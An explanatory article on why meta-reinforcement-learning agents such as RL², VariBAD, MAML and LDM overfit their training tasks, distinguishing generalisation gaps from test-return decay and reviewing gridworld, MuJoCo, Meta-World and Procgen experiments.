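# Why meta-reinforcement-learning policies overfit their training tasks and lose test return

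## What does a meta-reinforcement-learning agent learn, and what is test return?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains one agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a single problem by trial and error, and may need hundreds of thousands of steps. Meta-RL needs even more data during training, but the trained agent needs only a handful of attempts at each new problem. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) identifies a second drawback besides the extra data: training fits the learning procedure itself to the training tasks, so it may work less well on others.

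Sometimes the agent's reward on unseen tasks rises early in training and then falls, while its reward on the training tasks stays high or keeps improving.

### Tasks, episodes and trials

An agent might move on a flat surface and earn a reward only when it is near a goal it cannot see. Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here, positions) and actions (moves). A transition function gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function gives the reward. The MDP also includes a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a horizon T, the number of steps before the agent returns to a starting state.

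Each task is an MDP. The tasks in a family usually share their states and actions but differ in rewards or dynamics. For example, moving the goal changes the reward function, and making the floor slippery changes the transition function.

An episode is one run from a starting state to the horizon. Its return is the total reward, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. A policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed.

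A single episode leaves the agent little time to use what it discovers, so *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gives it several episodes on the same task, together called a trial. The agent returns to the start after each episode, but the goal stays in the same place until the trial ends.

Learning now happens at two speeds. Within a trial the agent adapts to the task in front of it, which the literature calls the inner loop. Across trials an outer loop, meta-training, samples tasks, runs a trial on each and adjusts the agent's parameters θ to raise

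J(θ) is the sum of the returns from episode K to the end of the trial, averaged over tasks M drawn from a distribution p(M).

When K is 0, every episode counts toward the return. With a larger K, the first K episodes don't count, so the agent can use them to explore, and agents trained this way learn to take more risks early. J(θ) averages over the whole task distribution, but training uses only the tasks that are sampled. If the designer fixes N training tasks in advance, training raises the average return over those N tasks.

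### A goal hidden on a semicircle

*Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2020) uses a problem that clearly shows what meta-RL aims for. The goal lies somewhere on a semicircle, at an angle between 0 and 180 degrees that defines the task, and the agent gets a reward only in a small zone around the goal. An agent that already knew the angle would walk straight to the goal every time. An agent that doesn't know it should search along the arc in the first episode until it finds a reward, then go directly to that spot in the second.

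That plan is the Bayes-optimal policy for this problem: the policy with the highest expected return when the task is unknown but its distribution is known. It acts on a belief, which is a probability for every possible task. The belief starts out equal to p(M) and changes after each step by Bayes' rule:

new belief in M ∝ old belief in M × the probability of the observed next state and reward if M were the true task.

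Suppose the goal is equally likely to lie anywhere on the arc. The agent's belief starts at 1/180 per degree. If the agent searches the first 60 degrees and finds nothing, the belief falls to zero there and rises to 1/120 per degree over the remaining 120 degrees. When the agent then receives a reward, the belief concentrates on one small zone and the search ends.

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) explain in *VariBAD* that the policy explores only as far as the information gained raises its return within the time left, so it may not explore at all when very few steps remain.

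*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) defines a learned policy's regret as how far it falls short of this Bayes-optimal policy, averaged over the full task distribution. A policy is Bayes-optimal only with respect to a particular distribution, which is the source of the problem with specialisation. If every goal lay on the left half of the arc, for example, the best policy would ignore the right half.

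### Four ways to adapt

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is out of reach in all but the smallest problems. Practical agents approximate it or settle for something simpler.

The **RL²** agent of Duan and colleagues is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal state that carries over from step to step. At each step it takes in the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode, then outputs the next action. The internal state persists across episodes and resets only between trials. A standard RL algorithm slowly tunes the network's weights to raise the reward of the whole trial. After training the weights stay fixed, so all adaptation to a new task happens in the internal state. That state is the agent's context, its summary of what has happened in the trial so far. Training can discover a search along the arc without anyone programming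 it, because searching raises the trial's reward.

Duan and colleagues tested how close RL² comes to the Bayes-optimal policy on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² earned an average total reward of 6.7, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index (a classical rule that is Bayes-optimal in a closely related setting) and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate Gittins runs, so the shortfall came from the outer RL algorithm rather than the size of the network. An agent can therefore miss the Bayes-optimal policy without overfitting, because training has not found that policy yet.

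**VariBAD**, by Zintgraf and colleagues, separates working out the task from acting on it. A recurrent encoder reads the trial so far and outputs a mean and a spread for a short vector m that represents the task. A decoder is trained to predict the states and rewards of the entire trial from m, including future steps, so m has to carry information about the task. The policy receives the current state together with the mean and spread, so it can behave differently when the task is still uncertain.

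At test time, VariBAD does not use its decoder or update its weights. From the second episode onward in a small gridworld with a hidden goal, a Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that was given the goal position. VariBAD did so from the third episode onward.

**MAML.** Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, keep ordinary learning in the inner loop and train only its starting point. On a new task the agent runs some episodes with its initial parameters θ, estimates the gradient of the return, and takes a step:

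θ′ = θ + α ∇J_task(θ).

MAML then runs fresh episodes with θ′. The outer loop changes θ to increase the return after the update, which requires differentiating through the update. MAML is poorly suited to the semicircle because it can change its behaviour only after collecting full episodes, so anything the agent discovers halfway along the arc has no effect until the next update.

PEARL, introduced by Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, also infers a hidden task variable, z. Its encoder produces a Gaussian estimate of z from each past transition and multiplies the estimates together, so the order of the transitions does not matter. The agent then draws one value of z, acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct, and updates its estimate.

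On the semicircle, this means the agent goes to one guessed spot after another, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy would sweep the arc. But PEARL learns off-policy, reusing stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, and it needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than the methods Rakelly and colleagues compared it with.

RL², variBAD and PEARL keep their weights fixed at test time and adapt only through what they infer about the task, so their response to an unfamiliar task depends entirely on the weights they learned in meta-training. MAML continues to update its weights, so it can keep improving on an unfamiliar task if it gets enough data, although the guarantee is weak and a single noisy gradient step can make it worse. Beck and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum, with MAML near the generalisation end and RL² near the specialisation end.

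### Two curves over training time

Let k count the updates of the outer loop. Freeze the agent after k updates, run it on a set of tasks, and average the return. The result depends only on k and on the set of tasks:

- **Training return**, R_train(k), is the average over the training tasks.
- **Test return**, R_test(k), is the average over test tasks, which never contribute to an update.
- The **generalisation gap** is R_train(k) − R_test(k).
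- **Test-return decay** is a fall from an earlier peak: the highest R_test(j) for any j up to k, minus R_test(k).

An agent's test return can decay over training even while the agent still improves from one episode to the next within a single trial, as it normally does. Test return also depends on which episodes count. Rakelly and colleagues report the return after the agent has already gathered two episodes of experience, while Zintgraf and colleagues care about the return from the first step. An agent that has become worse at exploring could look fine when the first two episodes are excluded but bad when they are counted.

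A gap and a decay are easy to confuse. Here are three invented training runs, each measured once early and once late:

| | Training return | Test return | Gap | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 8 → 9 | 6 → 6 | 2 → 3 | 0 |
| Run B | 8 → 9 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 5 | 2 |
| Run C | 8 → 6 | 6 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 2 |

In run A, the gap grows even though neither return falls, because the agent has learned something that helps only on the training tasks. In run B, further training has made the agent worse on new tasks, so stopping earlier would have produced a better agent. Test return also falls in run C, but the gap stays constant. The agent is getting worse on both training and new tasks, which suggests unstable training more than overfitting.

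Most published definitions cover only the gap between training and test return. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use "meta-overfitting" for an agent that adapts very well to its training tasks but cannot do the same on other tasks from the same distribution. Runs A and B both fit this definition. Hoppmann and Scholz also describe the usual routine, in which researchers check progress on validation tasks at intervals during training and run the test tasks once at the end. If test return falls from 6 to 4, that final test records only the 4. Detecting the decay requires measuring return on unseen tasks repeatedly during training.

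### Held-out tests and disjoint tests

"Unseen" has two meanings, and they lead to different experiments.

A held-out test uses new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, to measure whether the agent has learned the distribution or only the training tasks. Rakelly and colleagues ran one on the semicircle, with 100 random goals for training and another 100 for testing. If the goals are uniform on the arc, a test goal is on average about 0.9 degrees from the nearest training goal, so this test is fairly easy. The test gets harder as task diversity, the number of distinct training tasks, decreases. With only 10 training goals, the average distance would be about 9 degrees.

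Some popular benchmarks have too few tasks to support a held-out test. In one from Rakelly and colleagues' suite, a simulated cheetah must run either forward or backward, and an agent that memorised both tasks would score perfectly. The suite also has a version with held-out tasks, in which the cheetah must run at a target speed, with 100 speeds for training and 30 for testing.

A disjoint test takes its tasks from a region that training never samples. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, split the possible goal cells of a 7 by 7 gridworld into 18 for training and 27 for testing. This tests extrapolation, because the agent's training misleads it about where goals tend to be. Even an agent that had learned its training distribution perfectly would start by searching the 18 training cells, which never contain the goal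 in a test task. A low score on a disjoint test is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting to a sample than a low score on a held-out test.

For comparison, Lee and Chung also trained an oracle agent on the test tasks as well as the training tasks. The other agents cannot be expected to reach its score, since they need extra exploration to find out that the goals have moved.

Published labels do not always follow this distinction. *METTA* (2026) reports success rates on "unseen held-out task families" in Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Training excludes these families entirely, so the test is closer to a disjoint one. Words for declining performance also need careful reading. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the performance of baselines such as CORRO, an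 earlier method, "deteriorates" on tasks from outside the training distribution. This compares scores on two sets of test tasks and does not show whether either score was higher earlier in training.

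## What happened to test return in the gridworld experiment?

In a small gridworld, an RL² agent's return on unseen goals started high and then fell, while its return on the training goals reached the best possible level. Lee and Chung (2021) appear to have published the first clear report of this test-return decay in a meta-RL agent. The decay was a side result in their paper, which introduces a new agent, Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), and compares it with RL² and other agents.

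### The grid and its goals

The experiment uses a larger version of a gridworld that Zintgraf and colleagues built to demonstrate variBAD. In the original, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 by 5 grid and looks for a hidden goal, which can be anywhere except in the cells around the start. Training and test goals come from the same set. Zintgraf and colleagues left different training and test sets to future work.

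Lee and Chung took up that case. They widened the grid to 7 by 7, doubled the episode length to 30 steps, and split the 45 possible goals into 18 for training and 27 for testing. The training goals form two bands, one near the start and one along the far edges, with the test goals in between:

```
T  T  T  T  T  T  T
x  x  x  x  x  x  T
x  x  x  x  x  x  T
x  x  x  x  x  x  T
T  T  T  x  x  x  T
.  .  T  x  x  x  T
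S  .  T  x  x  x  T
```

Here S is the start, T a training goal, x a test goal, and a dot a cell that never holds a goal.

At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal or staying on it, and −0.1 for every other step. Each trial lasts four episodes and uses one of the 18 goals, picked at random.

The plots cover 100 million training steps. This is about 830,000 trials in total, or roughly 46,000 for each training goal. The agent can walk over the test cells freely during training, so they are familiar to it, but it never finds a reward there.

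### The agents and the oracles

The main baselines are RL² and variBAD. Lee and Chung ran both from the public variBAD code and doubled the recurrent network's internal state from 64 to 128 units to suit the larger grid.

LDM has the same kind of policy network as RL² but also trains it on imaginary tasks, which a model generates by mixing what LDM has learned about the training tasks. Without that model and its tasks, LDM reduces to RL², so the difference between the two agents' scores comes from those additions.

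The comparison also includes three other agents, Mixreg, E-MAML and ProMP. Mixreg is RL² with a simpler kind of mixing that directly blends the observed states and rewards of different training tasks. E-MAML and ProMP extend MAML with more emphasis on exploration. Both use networks without memory and, following their original code, run for 20 episodes per trial, while the other agents run for four.

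Lee and Chung also trained oracle versions of RL² and variBAD on all 45 goals. If an oracle does well on the test goals but the ordinary agent does badly, the network is large enough and the ordinary agent's poor performance must come from its training tasks.

### How return translates into goals found

The rewards make the scores easy to interpret. Suppose the agent reaches the goal at step s of an episode and stays there. It collects 1 on that step and on each remaining step, and pays 0.1 for each of the s − 1 steps before:

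return = (31 − s) − 0.1 × (s − 1).

For s = 6, this gives 25 − 0.5 = 24.5. An agent that never reaches the goal loses 0.1 thirty times and scores −3.

| What the agent does in the episode | Return |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at step 3 and stays | 27.8 |
| Reaches the goal at step 6 and stays | 24.5 |
| Reaches the goal at step 10 and stays | 20.1 |
| Reaches the goal at step 20 and stays | 9.1 |
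| Steps on the goal once and walks on | −1.9 |
| Never reaches the goal | −3.0 |

The 27 test goals are between 3 and 10 steps from the start, with an average distance of exactly 6 steps. A perfect agent, which knows where the goal is, would score between 20.1 and 27.8 on each test task and average 24.5.

If an agent walks straight to some of the test goals and misses the others, each miss lowers its return on that task by about 27.5 points. The average covers 27 tasks, so one missed goal lowers the mean test return by about 1 point. A drop of 5 points on the curve would then mean that the agent found about five fewer goals.

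This reading assumes that an agent that has found the goal goes straight back to it. An agent that searched again in every episode would arrive late, which would also lower the mean. A delay of one step on every task lowers the mean by 1.1 points, about as much as failing to reach one more goal. To distinguish late arrivals from missed goals, Lee and Chung also plot the number of test goals that each agent fails to reach.

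The same arithmetic gives a perfect agent a return of 23.3 on the training tasks, slightly less than on the test tasks, because 13 of the 18 training goals lie along the far edges. A perfect agent would therefore have a generalisation gap of about −1.2, and an agent with a measured gap of zero would be doing a little worse than it could on the test goals.

### Results in the fourth episode

Lee and Chung scored most agents on the fourth and last episode of the trial, but E-MAML and ProMP on their twentieth. By then a good agent should have finished exploring, so the comparison is fairer to methods that need several episodes to adapt.

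| Agent | Goals in training | Return on training goals | Result on test goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 18 | Optimal | High early in training, then decays |
| VariBAD | 18 | Optimal | Fails on most goals |
| Mixreg | 18, plus blended tasks | Optimal | Better than RL², worse than LDM |
| LDM | 18, plus imaginary tasks | Optimal | Reaches 19 of 27 goals on average |
| E-MAML, ProMP | 18 | Below optimal | Worse than LDM |
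| RL² and variBAD oracles | All 45 | Optimal | Reference for the other agents |

The agents with memory (RL², variBAD, Mixreg and LDM) all reached the same optimal return on the training goals. Their returns differed only on the test goals.

The RL² agent did well on the test goals at first. Then, in Lee and Chung's words, "as the policy overfits the training tasks, its test return decays". Its training return finished at the optimum, so the agent had not lost performance in general.

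The size of the decay is harder to determine because Lee and Chung plot the curve for RL² but don't report its peak or final value as numbers. They also smooth the results with a five-point moving average, which flattens any short peak.

The curve averages eight training runs that differ only in their random seeds, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the decline. But the average can fall gradually even if each run drops suddenly, as long as the drops come at different times. The plot shows the spread between runs as a shaded band but doesn't show individual runs, so it is unclear whether a typical RL² agent loses test goals one by one or many at once.

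"Overfits" is also an interpretation of the curve. Every run used the same 18 training goals, so the experiment does not show whether more goals would have delayed or prevented the fall in test return. Because this is a disjoint test, two explanations fit the fall. The agent may have memorised its training goals in a way that would lower its return even on new goals from the same region. Or it may have learned, correctly, that training goals are always near the start or along the far edges. Testing on held-out goals from those bands could help distinguish these explanations, but training used every goal in them.

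VariBAD had high training returns but failed on most of the test goals. This may be partly because its decoder in the gridworld has a separate output for each training goal, and so has no output for a reward in a test cell. The encoder learns only from the decoder's errors, not the policy's, so its context needs to distinguish only the 18 training goals.

LDM's decoder has a single output that can predict a reward for any cell. A version of variBAD with this kind of decoder might have done better, so variBAD's result is weak evidence about agents with variational encoders in general.

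On average, the LDM agent reached 19 of the 27 test goals. If it walked straight to those goals, and they were at the average distance, its mean test return would be about 16.4, compared with 24.5 for a perfect agent. Lee and Chung illustrate one test trial in which the agent searches the training cells first, then the test cells until it finds the goal. From the second episode on, it goes straight to the goal.

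This is how an agent that has never encountered a test goal should behave. LDM's result also shows that an agent can achieve high training return on these 18 goals and still perform much better on test goals than RL² did by the end of training.

### Why the first episode looks different

In the first episode, an agent has no information about where the goal is, so its score depends heavily on where it searches first. One 22-step route passes through all 18 training goals. It goes around the near band, along the bottom row to the right edge, up that edge, and back along the top row. An agent that follows this route always finds a training goal within the first episode. It would average about 17.2 on the training tasks in that episode, and 23.3 in later episodes, after it has found the goal.

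On a test task, most of that route is wasted. It crosses only three test cells, on the way from the near band to the far edge, and leaves the agent only 8 of its 30 steps. Lee and Chung found that the agents trained on 18 goals spent most of the first episode searching the training cells, and that their test returns were much lower in that episode than in the fourth.

The oracles have the opposite problem because they must consider all 45 cells, and an agent can visit at most 29 of them in 30 steps. Lee and Chung report that the oracles search the test cells before they go to the far edges, where most of the training goals are. As a result, the oracles scored lower on the 18 training goals in the first episode than agents trained only on those goals.

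For this reason, a low first-episode test return would be poor evidence of decay. Most of this handicap is gone by the fourth episode. Lee and Chung made episodes long enough for an agent to visit every cell in two episodes but not in one. After the 22-step route through the training cells, a second route of 26 steps covers all 24 test cells that the first one missed. An agent with no advance knowledge of the test goals could locate any of them by the end of the second episode and walk straight to it in the fourth.

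The oracles keep their initial advantage over a whole trial, but the grid's layout allows any agent to score perfectly in the fourth episode. When RL² loses test return in that episode, the loss comes more from how it acts after an unsuccessful search, or how it responds to a reward in an unexpected place, than from a shortage of time.

RL² gets no practice in either situation during training. In a training trial the goal is always in one of the 18 cells, so an agent that searches them all will find it and never has to decide what to do after a failed search.

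### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Lee and Chung also ran their own variant of the gridworld, moving the outer band of training goals inward so that some test goals lay beyond every training goal. They report only the final return for each goal, averaged over four seeds, so the results don't show whether test return decayed during training.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Imaginary Tasks*, the slides for Lee's doctoral thesis defence (2023), shows the gridworld curves again. The grid, the split of goals and the plots match those in the 2021 paper, so this looks like the same experiment and adds no independent evidence.

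Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the gridworld experiment in 2025 or 2026, although the code is public and other researchers use it. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), for example, took RL², variBAD and LDM from Lee and Chung's code and tested them with separate training and test tasks, but in simulated robot control rather than the gridworld. A useful re-run would report each seed's peak test return, the training step at which it occurred, and the final test return.

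The most similar recent experiment, in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a different grid. Its environment, ColorGrid, is a continuous two-dimensional world divided into square cells, each with its own reward. The agent must find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. The layout can also change, so any two cells may be adjacent. The experiment splits both the layouts and the reward functions into training and test sets, then trains a version of RL² that can learn from stored experience.

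Adding more layouts or more reward functions improved the agent's performance on unseen ones, but closing the gap between training and test performance required a diverse mixture of both. These results, from a second gridworld, support the view that an RL² agent specialises when its training tasks have too little variety. However, the experiment compares the generalisation gaps of agents with different training sets, so Lee and Chung's single curve is still the only gridworld evidence that test return decays.

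## Does the decay also appear in simulated control and larger environments?

Outside the gridworld, the clearest case of test-return decay comes from a simulated running robot, also in Lee and Chung's paper. The agent whose return decayed was LDM, which they designed to prevent overfitting. A small robot-arm study also describes a slight fall. Most other work on larger environments reports a generalisation gap, often from a single score at the end of training, which cannot show whether test return fell during training. The few papers that track performance on unseen tasks throughout training mostly report no fall.

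### Three control problems with a missing middle

Lee and Chung built three problems in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robot-control research. Two involve a four-legged robot called the Ant, and the third involves a two-legged runner called the Half-cheetah. In all three, the test tasks lie between the training tasks.

| Problem | Training tasks | Test tasks | Tasks used for the test score |
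|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-direction: move in a target direction | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | All four |
| Ant-goal: reach a target position | Any angle, at a distance of 0–1 or 2.5–3 from the start | Any angle, at a distance of 1–2.5 | Distance 1.75, at four angles |
| Half-cheetah-velocity: run at a target speed | Speeds of 0–0.5 or 3–3.5 | Speeds of 0.5–3 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

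The test tasks are disjoint from the training tasks but lie within their extremes. During training, the Half-cheetah passes through every test speed whenever it accelerates from rest to 3.25, but it never has to hold one. An agent that always ran at the nearest speed in its training ranges would miss the five test speeds by 0.65 on average.

The rewards are also more informative than in the gridworld. At every step, the Half-cheetah agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between its speed and the target, and the Ant-goal agent loses more the farther it is from the goal. In Ant-direction, the agent earns reward for its speed along the target direction. Every step therefore gives the agent some information about the task, whereas a gridworld agent that misses the goal learns only that one more cell is empty. LDM's return was nearly the same in the first 200-step episode of a trial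 as in the second and last. Poor searching is therefore an unlikely cause of any decay in test return on these problems.

In the second episode, LDM had the highest test return of the agents that had not trained on the test tasks, though the variBAD oracle did better. The ordinary variBAD agent had low test returns despite high training returns in both Ant problems. In discussing the three problems, Lee and Chung don't mention a fall in test return for RL², the agent whose test return decayed in the gridworld.

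### How the mix of tasks changes the decay

LDM learns from 16 workers, copies of the agent that gather experience in parallel. Some workers practise on real training tasks and the rest on imaginary tasks that LDM generates. In Half-cheetah-velocity, Lee and Chung trained versions with 2 to 5 of the 16 workers on generated tasks, or between 12.5% and 31% of the agent's practice, using four random seeds for each version.

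All four versions started with a higher test return than RL², but it then decayed. With few workers on generated tasks, test return soon fell to RL²'s level. More of these workers slowed the decay, but with five, the agent had trouble learning the real tasks. Lee and Chung chose four such workers for the Half-cheetah and two for the Ant problems.

They explain the decay by saying that the real training tasks come to dominate the policy updates. The speed of the decay varied with the mix of tasks, which supports this explanation and makes the experiment more informative than the gridworld curve, where the training tasks never varied.

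Raising the number of workers on generated tasks from 2 to 5 also cuts the number on real tasks from 14 to 11, so the agent gets less real practice per training step. If the decay depended only on the amount of real practice, it would start about 27% later (14/11 ≈ 1.27). Lee and Chung don't report when each curve starts to fall, so it is hard to tell whether the delay was longer than that.

It is also unclear why real tasks would dominate more as training goes on, since the mix of real and generated tasks stays constant within each run. Updates from the real tasks might grow relative to those from the generated tasks, or the generated tasks might become less useful as the model that produces them changes, but the experiment didn't measure either possibility.

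Since LDM is RL² with generated tasks added, a fall to RL²'s level suggests that the generated tasks stopped protecting it from overfitting. RL² itself may have specialised to its training tasks so early that its test return never rose and then fell, which could explain why Lee and Chung mention no decay in it here. This is a guess, because they report no separate measurement of RL²'s earliest updates.

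### Ant-direction: return falls on the training tasks too

In Ant-direction, RL²'s return gradually fell on the four training directions themselves. Lee and Chung observed that RL²-based agents trained on only a few tasks often collapse into a single behaviour because they fail to learn sharp boundaries between the tasks.

As a simplified example of how such a collapse affects the two curves, suppose the robot always moves at speed 1 and its reward is its speed along the target direction. At first it runs in the target direction on each training task, and in one of the two training directions nearest the target on each test task. Later the policy collapses, and the robot always runs toward 0°.

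| Behaviour | Mean reward, training directions | Mean reward, test directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or nearest training direction | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Always toward 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running at 45° to the target direction still earns cos 45° ≈ 0.71. After the collapse, the agent earns 1 on one training direction, −1 on the opposite one and 0 on the other two, which averages to zero. Its rewards on the four test directions also average to zero.

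A falling test curve is not enough to show that RL² overfits in Ant-direction. Its test return drops from 0.71 to 0, but its return on the training tasks drops even more, closing the gap between the two.

The collapse also complicates the comparison with LDM, which had higher training returns than RL² in all three problems even though it trained partly on generated tasks. Some of LDM's advantage on the test directions may come from avoiding the collapse.

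### Repeating the tests with other robots

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* uses the same training ranges and test tasks for all three problems. Its experiments ran RL², variBAD and LDM for 200 million steps with five random seeds, but its MuJoCo plots show only the final performance of these agents, so they don't show whether test return decayed during training. It also includes a harder version of Ant-direction, which uses only 0° and 90° for training and includes test directions outside that range. Most of the agents struggled with it.

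An older experiment did record test return throughout training. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Task Embedding and Shared Policy*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a wheeled robot, an Ant and two jointed arms to reach target points. Each robot had 100 training targets inside a circle, 100 held-out test targets inside the same circle, and 100 disjoint test targets in a ring around it. Every 25 updates, they let the agent adapt three times to each task and measured its return on all three sets.

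Every method's learning curve on the held-out targets resembled its training curve. On the ring, MAML and the other baselines did poorly, while the new agent, TESP, still performed well. Lan and colleagues call the baselines' poor results overfitting, but they describe a gap rather than a fall from an earlier peak.

Two of their choices could have hidden a decay. Their curves average only the best three of ten random seeds, which may exclude runs that deteriorated. They also left out RL² because earlier work had found that recurrent agents overfit completely to the training distribution, so the curves cover both kinds of test but not the type of agent that decayed in the gridworld.

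### Robot arms

The robot-arm benchmark Meta-World has several modes. ML1 keeps one skill, such as pushing an object, and varies the goal position. ML10 and ML45 train on 10 and 45 skills and test on five others, so they are disjoint tests. The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes its task.

Atamuradov (2025) reports the only decline in test success, in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*. He trained MAML for 300 updates. Early on, the agent succeeded more often on the test skills than on the training skills. Later, its training success kept rising, while its test success "plateaus and slightly declines". Its final success rate was 21.0% on the training skills and 13.2% on the test skills.

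This resembles the gridworld pattern, and it occurred in an agent that adapts by gradient steps. But the evidence is weak. Atamuradov doesn't report the size of the decline or the number of training runs, and mentions only the plateau in the abstract and conclusion. The average also depends heavily on one skill. The final success rate was 42% for closing a door, 20% for sweeping an object into a hole, 4% for opening a drawer and zero for the other two skills. A ten-point drop in door closing alone would lower the average by two points.

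Atamuradov interprets the early lead on the test skills as broad generalisation that later gives way to specialisation. The test skills may instead have been easier for a barely trained arm, which can sometimes push a door shut.

*Meta-World+* (2025) offers a better-controlled comparison, tracking the test success of MAML and RL² through training on ML10 and ML45 with ten random seeds. Each measurement follows ten adaptation episodes and covers three episodes per goal position. The paper reports that test success was modest but did not decline. MAML performed about the same with 10, 25 or 45 training skills.

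This is some evidence against a large, general decay on these benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out decay in a minority of runs. *Meta-World+* plots the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Its meta-RL learning curves also show only test success, so we can't tell from them how far the agents had specialised on their training skills.

Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, plot training and test success over five random seeds. Their agent, ECET, uses a transformer, a neural network that can look back over many earlier inputs at once. On ML10, ECET exceeded 80% success on the training skills but reached only about 35% on the test skills. On ML45, it exceeded 60% on the training skills and reached about 40% on the test skills. Shala and colleagues report no decay, despite these large gaps between training and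 test success.

ECET did much better on held-out tests. In the ML1 pushing task, it reached 100% success on training goals and more than 80% on new ones. In ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark, it outperformed the other agents at stacking cubes from new starting positions. It succeeded in 39% of tests on a harder task, picking up different objects.

The other agents in the ML10 and ML45 comparison, including RL² and variBAD, had not learned many of the training skills after 50 million steps. They may not have trained long enough to specialise in the training tasks, so their curves are weak evidence against a late decay.

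A test can also be too hard for a decay to show up. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* tests the agent MetaBFM on ML45. Its success on the training skills rises over 25 episodes of a trial when the exploration settings are suitable, but stays near zero on the five test skills at every setting. Even repeated measurements during training could show little decay if test success never rose much above zero.

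How much performance an agent loses at test time depends on where the test tasks lie relative to the training tasks. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, RL² succeeded in 98% of pushing attempts when the training and test goals came from the same region. It succeeded in 79% when the test goals were in an inner area excluded from training, and in 38% when training covered only that inner area and the test goals lay around it. These are final scores from separately trained agents, so they don't show whether performance declined during training.

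### Visual games

*A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2020) reports an early example of overfitting with many more tasks. Alver and Precup trained RL² on two games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. In a modified version of Coinrun, the agent looks for a coin at the far left or far right of a level. In Heist, it collects keys, opens doors and reaches a gem. Picking up the coin or gem earns 10 points, and the agent sees only a small area around itself.

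Each trial had two episodes. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent explored in the first episode and went directly to the target in the second, even on new levels.

Alver and Precup then varied the number of Procgen training levels from 10 to 100,000 and tested on new levels. They trained for 25 million steps on easy versions of the games, in which only the layout changed, and for 100 million steps on the regular versions. Small training sets produced large gaps between training and test scores in the second episode, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. At the training-set sizes then recommended, 200 easy or 500 regular levels, the gap was still large. It was smaller in Heist, but only because the training scores were low too.

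The difficulty of the training levels also mattered. In Heist, an agent trained only on easy levels could generalise to a mixture of difficulties, but in Coinrun it needed mixed levels in training. Alver and Precup attribute the difference to the danger of exploring in Coinrun, where an agent can die in the first episode and carry nothing useful into the second.

These are all final scores, averaged over three runs, so they show a gap but not whether test return decayed during training. The experiment does show that RL² needs many training tasks to generalise in a visual environment, even when the training and test levels come from the same generator.

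### Agents with long memories

Recent papers often call memory-based meta-RL "in-context reinforcement learning". Many of their plots show performance during a trial rather than during training, so they cannot show whether test return decays as training continues.

In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) train a transformer agent that periodically condenses its past experience into summaries. They compare it with a full-context transformer, which keeps its whole history. In their main task, a simulated robot finds a series of objects in a home. Training uses 11,100 arrangements of objects in 37 homes, and validation uses 108 arrangements in 12 unseen homes. A trial lasts 4,096 steps in training but 32,000 in validation.

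Both agents improve for roughly the first 10,000 steps of a validation trial and then get worse. Gupta and colleagues attribute the decline to the trial being much longer than the training trials. The weights don't change during a trial, so the decline is not test-return decay.

The plots of training and validation performance also show results over the steps of a trial. On the training homes, Memo performs equally well with summaries of 16, 32 or 64 tokens (units of the agent's memory) for about 7,500 steps. After that, the 16- and 64-token versions get worse faster than the 32-token version. An agent that writes summaries at fixed intervals does worse on the training homes than one that writes them at randomised intervals does on the validation homes. The fixed-interval agent's weak validation score therefore comes at least partly from learning the training task badly.

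Gupta and colleagues report no decay. Their evidence about training time comes from two checkpoints of each agent, saved after 700 million and 1 billion steps. Both Memo checkpoints succeeded more often in the unseen homes than either checkpoint of the full-context transformer. The full-context agent's paths were less efficient than Memo's at 700 million steps, but by 1 billion they were nearly as efficient as Memo's had been at 700 million.

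Two checkpoints can't rule out an earlier peak. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also fell along a cosine curve to zero at 1 billion steps. By 700 million steps it was about a fifth of its maximum, so the last 300 million steps could change the policy less than the same number of earlier steps.

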